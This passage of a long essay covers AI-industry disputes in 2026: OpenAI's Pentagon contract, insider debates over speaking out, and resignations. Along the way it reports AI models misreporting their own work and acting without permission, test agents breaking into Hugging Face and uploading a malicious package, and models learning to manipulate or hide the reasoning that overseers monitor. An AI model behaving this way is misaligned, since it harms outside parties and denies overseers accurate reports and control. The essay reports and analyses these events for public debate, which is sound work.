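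Nolan also reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, left the company because of the deal. She said that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected to the process as well as the contract. Altman's memo had promised some deliberation, but the announcement came about a day later.

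### What the contract says

On 28 February, OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the administration's preferred name for the Defense Department. The company claimed that the agreement had stronger safeguards than any earlier one for classified work. But the published extract allowed "all lawful purposes" and defined most limits by reference to existing law. Critics quickly pointed out that a promise to obey the law adds little. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claims about surveillance misleading at best, and The Intercept (2026) complained that readers had to take them on trust.

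On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on surveillance. The published terms then stood as follows:

| Use | What the terms rule out | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | Deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with data bought from companies | Surveillance that the government calls unintentional, and surveillance of foreigners |
| Autonomous weapons | Directing a weapon independently where law or department policy requires human control | Cases where the rules don't require human control |
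| Other high-stakes decisions | Taking decisions that the same rules reserve for a person | Decisions that the rules don't reserve |
| Work for intelligence agencies such as the NSA | All of it, without a new agreement | The terms of a new agreement |

The mention of bought data is a real improvement. An agency that needs a warrant to get someone's location from a phone company may be able to buy similar information from a data broker, and AI makes it much easier to identify the people in such data.

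The department writes its own policy on weapons and could relax it. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. But the published extract gives a date only for the directive on weapons. The company also relies on practical barriers. The models run only in the cloud and not on weapons, OpenAI operates its own filters, and employees with security clearances monitor the work. OpenAI says it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. That may be difficult, because American law usually doesn't let a contractor end a contract when the government is at fault, and the company has not published the clause that would allow it.

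### Barak's tax inspectors

Barak would rather his company did nothing related to weapons or spying, but he defended the agreement, with reservations, in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026). Most of the essay is about a danger he thinks people neglect, that AI could destroy democracy without being very clever or disobeying anyone.

Authoritarian governments have needed large, obedient bureaucracies. In East Germany, about one in a hundred people informed for the secret police, in addition to its full-time staff. Such a system is expensive, and its members can leak, resign or refuse. Carlini made a similar point about dictators needing to keep fewer people happy. Barak added an example in which the AI is well behaved. Suppose AI agents replace the staff of the American tax agency, and its leaders order investigations of their political enemies. Each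 agent receives one name, examines that person's accounts and asks reasonable questions, but it can't know that someone chose the name for political reasons. A human inspector who reads the news may notice that everyone she investigated this month gave money to the opposition.

The example also exposes a weakness in Barak's idea of alignment. He wants systems to follow their rules and to use their own judgement only where the rules don't cover a case, and every agent in the example does so. Better alignment research would not help, because somebody has to see the whole list of names and have the power to object to it.

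Barak thought people were paying too much attention to the wording of the contract, and that the real test would be OpenAI's safeguards and how well it could monitor what the models did. He was glad the intelligence agencies were excluded for the time being, because their work is the most sensitive, and he thought this partly made up for the missing protection for foreigners. He did not think the Pentagon had lost much from the ban on autonomous weapons. Armies want autonomous drones mainly because they keep working when an enemy jams their signals, so a model in a distant data centre is poorly suited to flying them. He was more concerned that the models might eventually help people select targets, and wanted very extensive testing before that happened.

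He also argued that safeguards need not be perfect to prevent *mass* surveillance, which takes so many requests that even a weak monitor would probably flag some of them. This is why he preferred detecting misuse to trying to block it.

Monitoring works only if the monitor can tell improper requests from proper ones. A request to match two lists of names looks much the same whether the people on them are foreign soldiers or American protesters. If the monitor flags proper requests as often as improper ones, its alarms don't help identify abuse. Barak accepted that surveillance would need different methods from those developers use against biological and cyber attacks, though he thought the same general process of measuring and reducing risk would apply. Secrecy makes the problem worse. As he wrote, the public might never have learned how far the NSA had overreached without Edward Snowden,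 who leaked its documents in 2013.

### What the protests changed

OpenAI's new language of 2 March followed three days of public criticism. The company said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible and did not credit the critics, but it had called the first version sufficient on 28 February, so the criticism probably contributed to the change. The government did not give way to Anthropic, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

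In 2018, protests by Google employees helped persuade the company not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone images. In the spring of 2026, some employees asked Google to stay out of classified work. Their main worry, according to The Next Web, was that Google can't see prompts or its models' responses on a network cut off from the internet, so it couldn't enforce any limits on their use. Google still signed a deal for "any lawful purpose" and told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military, as Fortune (2026) reported.

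Fortune gives some reasons why Google's staff had less power than in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had agreed to similar terms, so Google could say that it was doing nothing unusual. It could also point to what had happened to Anthropic after it refused. By 2026 a protest had to persuade managers to risk being blacklisted by their own government, whereas in 2018 it only had to make a contract embarrassing.

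### Who could stop a release?

None of these objectors could stop the decisions they opposed. The testers gave impressions and the council gave advice. Altman said he would consult the safety teams about the Pentagon, but he did not say they could refuse. Hitzig and Kalinowski made their objections public by resigning.

In September 2026, by contrast, a safety objection was a formal part of a release decision. Zeff (2026) reports in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October launch. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

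OpenAI had promised this kind of decision after the GPT-4o update, when it said that deception could block a launch. It is hard to know how much the promise mattered, because the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier and another incident would have been very damaging. The cancellation also delayed OpenAI by only weeks, since outside researchers were already testing GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

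Jain's researchers had the advantage of a problem they could measure, since testers can give two models the same tasks and count the lies. Objections like Hitzig's and Kalinowski's, however reasonable, don't fit easily into a procedure built around test results, because no test before launch can show what advertising will do to a company's principles in five years, or whether a government will keep its word on a secret network.

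A formal procedure also does not depend on one person staying. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems before Jain, left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Joshua Achiam. Axios reported no explanation from any of them. Several senior managers with no connection to safety left in the same weeks, as the company prepared to go public, and *Wired* described a messy reorganisation of the alignment teams. The exits are not evidence of a protest, because any of these circumstances, or a private reason, could explain a departure.

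Barak's proposal would extend the procedure to cover at least one of the four disputes. He wants companies to track the use of AI for mass surveillance, selective prosecution and similar abuses as they track biological weapons and cyberattacks, with tests, thresholds and public reports. If secrecy prevents a company from publishing the results, he thinks it can still publish its testing methods. In his example of the tax inspectors, checking one request at a time would find nothing wrong, so testers would need to look for patterns across thousands of requests, and the customer would have to let them. Barak was confident that researchers could learn to measure these risks given enough time, but less confident that they would have it.

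## The 2025 argument over speaking out and the resignation of September 2026

People can be moderate in their beliefs about AI risk or in their tactics for reducing it, and many are moderate in only one. Barak is moderate in both, since he doesn't expect doom and opposes a pause. Evan Hubinger is much more worried about extinction, but his tactics are moderate, since he works on alignment inside Anthropic. Someone else might put the chance of extinction at only 2% and still want governments to halt AI development, because she thinks nobody is entitled to impose that risk on the whole world.

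In 2025 a dispute broke out on LessWrong, the website where Yudkowsky's list and the DeepMind team's response had appeared. Most of those involved thought the danger was serious, but they disagreed about whether people in or near the companies should work quietly for small improvements or call publicly for a halt.

### Asking companies for small changes

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, the non-profit where Ryan Greenblatt works, and tries to persuade AI companies to adopt cheap safety measures. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025), he called people who do this "moderates" and people who campaign for costly restrictions on AI "radicals". The terms describe strategies rather than beliefs, and Shlegeris himself thinks of AI companies as complicated machines, full of intelligent and often well-meaning people, that are "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the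 destruction of the world".

Shlegeris accepted the common complaint that people who deal with AI companies become too friendly towards them. But he thought moderates also had a huge advantage, because the people they need to convince know the subject. If he bluffs about AI, company staff notice and think less of him. If they find a weak step in his argument, he has to look for better evidence, and he expects to change his mind sometimes. Campaigners address politicians and the public, who mostly know and think little about AI, so a striking claim may work better than a careful one. Shlegeris also makes specific requests and can see whether companies act on them, whereas a campaigner may never learn whether a friendly politician was sincere.

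Yudkowsky replied that moderates are selected for believing things that sound reasonable. He cited two Open Philanthropy analyses, one that put the median date for AGI at about 2050 and one by Carlsmith that estimated existential risk at 5%. He misstated one of Carlsmith's figures as only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build AI agents. The 80% was for strong incentives to build a much more specific kind of system, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The 2050 date now looks far too late, but one reader pointed out that anyone can call a mistake obvious once the answer is known, so people should credit correct predictions and ignore claims that everybody should have known.

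Another reader noticed that Shlegeris had defended moderate strategies while Yudkowsky was attacking moderate beliefs. Other critics did address strategy. One suggested that it may be easier to think clearly about small changes only because they raise easier questions, and compared Shlegeris to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Another thought that friendship distorts judgement more than Shlegeris allowed, since the better you know people, the harder it is to see that their work does harm.

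An expert audience can correct only the mistakes it recognises. Company staff will object to a false claim about how developers train a model, but they are less likely to question the assumption that their company should keep building, because most of them accepted it by working there. Shlegeris's advantage therefore applies best to questions such as which safeguard works, and least to whether companies should keep building, the question radicals care about most. He said that it was not a strong reason to believe moderates are right. He works outside the companies and thought that working inside one carried substantial risks for a person's judgement.

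The strategy has had some success. A reader asked whether it had persuaded any company to do anything, and one answer was that companies now study *AI control* (methods that limit the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned) and to some extent plan to use it. The example was DeepMind's safety plan, which treats a model like a potentially untrustworthy employee.

### Should worried staff call for a ban?

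In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, published on 19 September 2025, Bagiński and Buteau (2025) addressed people who join AI companies to make them safer but privately think the race is unacceptably likely to end in disaster and would prefer a ban on AGI. They wanted these people to say publicly what they already believed, and they wanted staff with influence to make sure that colleagues could speak without retaliation.

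Several company employees answered. Leo Gao of OpenAI said, as he often had before, that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it killing everyone seems really bad, and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid this. The next reply was probably Barak's. Its writer disagreed with much of the post and opposed a ban or a pause, but supported Gao in speaking his mind and thought AI companies should have a culture where employees feel free to do so. The writer also planned to review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Barak published his "non-review" of it nine days after the post appeared.

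Another OpenAI employee, who worked on making models more capable, gave a fuller defence of continuing the work. He thought dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but that the chance of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades was tiny. He argued that killing everyone is very hard, that few people will want to do it, and that many will try to prevent it once they see what such systems can do. His estimate assumed that people would respond this way. He opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits, and because computing power would accumulate during the pause and allow a sudden leap when it ended. But he would happily support banning dangerous kinds of superintelligence in advance.

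An employee who worked on capabilities at Anthropic took almost the opposite view of the risk but also stayed in his job. He called humanity's approach to AI incredibly reckless and was about 70% confident that a decades-long worldwide halt would be better than the present course. He thought it was valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence. He would probably quit if he believed that many people at rival companies felt as he did, but he didn't expect them to act on such feelings.

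This is a common coordination problem. Suppose 1,000 worried employees would each sign a statement if they knew 200 others were signing. They may all stay silent for years because each thinks the others are content.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the most detailed case against speaking out. He did not think a ban was politically achievable, or that governments would carry one out well. He expected a public call for one to either go unnoticed or annoy people inside the company, and senior managers might then listen less to safety researchers in general. He preferred to argue internally. He would have been shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, could be persuaded to publicly ask everyone, themselves included, to shut down.

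Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, replied that silence misleads people, because politicians hear company researchers talk hopefully about alignment and conclude that the experts have the problem under control. He thought even 12 respected people at one laboratory could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Nanda conceded that his own interviews might give viewers a false impression. He said that company communications departments often require the right to edit podcasts, and that listeners should never assume a company employee is fully speaking his mind.

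Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that around 2022, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts. Most of the comments from outside the research team concerned how a text would come across, not whether it was correct. Such reviews can make it harder to learn what insiders believe, because they can silence a doom sceptic who thinks his company exaggerates as well as a colleague who thinks it is reckless.

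### The test break-ins

The argument gained new evidence in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. In the following weeks Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, which it analysed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its testers had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and the models broke into real outside systems. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

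In one respect this is a familiar security failure. Somebody connected a test system to a live network, and the remedy is to isolate the system properly and check the isolation before testing. LeCun took this view when he blamed badly designed sandboxes. Better isolation would have prevented the harm in all of Anthropic's cases, whatever the models were inclined to do.

The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but it doesn't explain why they carried on. A human security tester who saw signs of being inside a stranger's network would be expected to stop and call someone. Anthropic found that its models had discounted such signs and pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. OpenAI's agents behaved a little better in one way. According to *An Alien Mind*, an essay by the company's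 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, they kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training.

LeCun said that OpenAI's agents had done exactly what people had asked. Samuel Marks of Anthropic said of the break-ins in general that "no one asked them to do this". Each is partly right, because people had asked the models to complete hacking tasks but not to attack real companies. A doom sceptic can fairly say that the incidents show carelessness about limits and no wish for power, but an alarmed researcher can answer that such carelessness is enough to cause a disaster in a sufficiently capable system.

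### A letter that doom sceptics could sign

About a week after the Hugging Face break-in became public, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers warned that once AI automates AI research, capabilities may grow faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" that automation. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and gave no probability of catastrophe.

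This solved the coordination problem that the Anthropic employee had described, since nobody had to go first. The letter also attracted people with very different beliefs. Gao signed because he thought the world was locked in a deadly race. Nanda signed because he thought a change of pace might become necessary and would need preparation. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised his followers he would fight to keep any pause from becoming permanent. Joshua Achiam, who once put the chance of everyone being dead within ten years at one in a million, signed too. So did Amodei, Pachocki and Saachi Jain, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

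The letter had far more signers than the 50 Nanda had thought possible, but this does not refute him, because the letter asked for much less than a shutdown. Soares thought it asked for too little. Its opening line says that a better future "is not guaranteed". He complained that this was a strange way to describe a disagreement between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2% to 20% and others who put it above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought stronger wording would have reduced the number of signatures.

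### From Pachocki's essay to Coxon's resignation

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Pachocki published his essay three days later. He expected AI to drive more and more of its own development over the next few years, and he called for "extreme caution". He did not say how likely a catastrophe was. His main evidence was technical and concerned the method OpenAI relies on most to check whether its models are aligned.

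A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI rewards the model for good results but avoids rewarding or punishing the working itself. The model therefore has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there, and the company can read the working to look for one. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which blurs the boundary they were trying to keep.
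- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Newer models can do much more without writing anything down.

This weakens one of Barak's reasons for optimism, because he places much of his hope in models that monitor other models. Pachocki thought researchers might overcome the problems, and said Astra was significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But he believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

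He also said the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI. On 28 August, nine days before the essay, his company, OpenAI, began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

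On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the risks well but believed that no rival would be as responsible, and so felt they had to get there first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his claim that the people developing AI sincerely think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

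Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade". That means by 2036, whereas Coxon's "end of the decade" presumably means about 2030. Hubinger did not join Coxon in calling Anthropic irresponsible. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him as believing that the company "is trying its best", although it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

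Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In his view, researchers could so far only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour, not reliably align them. The same month, Paul Christiano warned of a near-term loss of control as he joined OpenAI's board.

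### Answers from the other side

Executives at both companies answered that safety and capability need not conflict. As Nolan summarised their case, more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend most of the time. Pachocki's comparison of Astra with its predecessor supports this. The executives accepted that the consequences can be worse when a more powerful model goes wrong, which is close to Barak's view that alignment is improving more slowly than the stakes are rising.

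Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to slowing down for a different reason. Axios quoted him saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". That is an argument against the United States pausing alone, but not against the July letter, whose signers asked for an international effort for this reason. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with.

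The OpenAI employee argued that few people will want to kill everyone and many will act to prevent it. Events since 2025 make it look more likely that many will act. After the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated, and more than 1,300 employees eventually signed the July letter. But that few people want to kill everyone now looks less reassuring, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need a wish to harm anyone. His estimate also depended on dangerous superintelligence taking a long time to arrive, and by September OpenAI's chief scientist expected AI to be improving itself within a few years.

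Doom sceptics can still point out that none of the September statements contained a new argument for a high probability of catastrophe. Hubinger called his figure a personal opinion. Marks and Pachocki described methods that don't work well enough, which shows that developers couldn't rule out a catastrophe, not that one is likely. Reaching 10% also requires believing that a very capable system would seek power and that people would fail to stop it, and moderate insiders dispute those steps.

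### Was it marketing?

Warnings that AI could overpower humanity also make it sound powerful, and the timing made people suspicious. Anthropic had filed in June to sell shares to the public, reportedly hoping for a valuation close to $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own offering at more than $1 trillion.

The theory fits some of the statements poorly. A company trying to impress investors might call its technology dangerously capable, but it would hardly want its head of alignment research to add that it had no plan for controlling the next stage, because that invites regulation and lawsuits. Coxon had left and was accusing his former employer of acting irresponsibly.

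The companies' sincerity is easier to test by what they do. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Pachocki had just suggested that outside auditors could enforce safety standards. He may well have meant it, since the chief scientist of a large company doesn't run its lobbying. But the lobbying is better evidence than the essay of what OpenAI will accept. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards the law didn't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. Ball admitted it did not have such a policy yet.

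### How many employees agree?

Two current Anthropic employees backed Coxon in the days after he resigned. LinkedIn listed 5,567 people at the company that summer, so they were about one in 2,800. The July letter is a better guide to opinion, though still a poor one. Mowshowitz reproduced a count by the AI researcher Andrew Trask:

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
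| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The other 96% may have had reasons other than disagreement for not signing. Some had probably never seen the letter before it came out, some may have feared for their careers, and many sell software or run offices and have no particular view. The signers include people who don't expect doom, such as viemccoy and Achiam.

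The count gives some support to Marks's claim about senior staff. Mowshowitz noted that far more than 4% of the best-known people at these companies had signed. But he thought the organisers had focused on recruiting such people, which would produce the same pattern even if junior staff were just as worried. Senior staff may also find it safer to sign, so the letter can't establish that Marks is right, though he may be.

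Public statements also overrepresent alarmed employees, because those who think their company is endangering the world have a reason to resign and explain why. Colleagues who think the danger is small have no such reason to resign in protest.

### Stay or leave?

Coxon's resignation raised the question of whether others should follow him. In *Against SURA* (short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argued that they should not. He attacked the idea that worried employees must quit and worried companies must stop, whatever their rivals do.

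Alexander preferred a global pause, which he called Plan A. If nobody could arrange one, he wanted a backup, Plan C, in which the leading companies that take alignment seriously would stay ahead and use their lead for alignment research when they were on the verge of superintelligence. If two such companies were jointly six months ahead of a reckless competitor, they would stop together for almost six months, study alignment with the help of their very advanced models, and release a system just before the competitor would. A two-month lead would allow only two months of research. Alexander considered the plan dangerous but couldn't think of a better one for a world without a pause. It needs good alignment teams at the leading companies, so a wave of resignations would damage it.

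Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum and had admired Alexander since his teens, replied in November with *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin 2026). He objected that Plan C was functionally the same as a much cruder nationalist argument: AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we must build it faster than everyone else. He said he had only medium confidence in his view.

Buterin's comparison leaves out Plan C's promise to stop, which the nationalist version lacks. But Plan C works only if a company keeps that promise when its lead is most valuable and its investors are most eager. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if necessary. A joint pause is easier to keep than a solitary one, since neither company loses ground to the other, but the change shows that a company can revise such a promise when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI, however,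 did cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, though this set the company back weeks rather than months.

Whether someone should leave depends partly on their job. If an alignment researcher leaves, somebody less worried may replace her. A capabilities researcher who leaves slows the company slightly but loses whatever influence he had. Either can also stay and speak out, as Hubinger and Marks did. Soares had cited Hubinger in 2025 as proof that an Anthropic employee could speak out and keep his job.

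### Proposals for limits

After the Hugging Face break-in, *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), on Alexander's blog, listed steps a company could take short of stopping on its own. The company could declare that it would slow down if all its competitors agreed, even at the risk of an antitrust lawsuit. It could also lobby for a coordinated slowdown and have a team work out the details. The post included a half-serious suggestion that Claude end every answer by calling for such a slowdown.

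By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders had done something like the first of these. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

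Pachocki suggested measuring a model's ability by its *perplexity*, which shows how well it predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

Perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. If the probability is one in four, the perplexity is 4. A lower perplexity is better, so an agreement would set a minimum, and companies would need permission to go below it.

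Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he found serious faults in the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks rather than predicting text, so a company at the limit could keep making its model better at hacking or AI research without lowering its perplexity.

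Moderate insiders would recognise the form of this proposal. It lets development continue and, like DeepMind's safety plan, assumes that capability will rise in steps small enough for people to check their safeguards between them. The reason for it came from people who were more alarmed. Pachocki had argued that no laboratory could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer, and Altman and Brockman said they wanted to avoid a loss of human control. Alarmed employees and doom sceptics could likewise both support the July letter's request for the option of slowing down. The resemblance doesn't prove that moderate insiders influenced the proposal, since a company that wants to keep selling AI has its own reasons to prefer gradual limits to a ban.

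Moderate arguments seem to have played little part in the campaign against Anthropic. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Coxon had the same complaint. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. They could agree about Anthropic's conduct without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.
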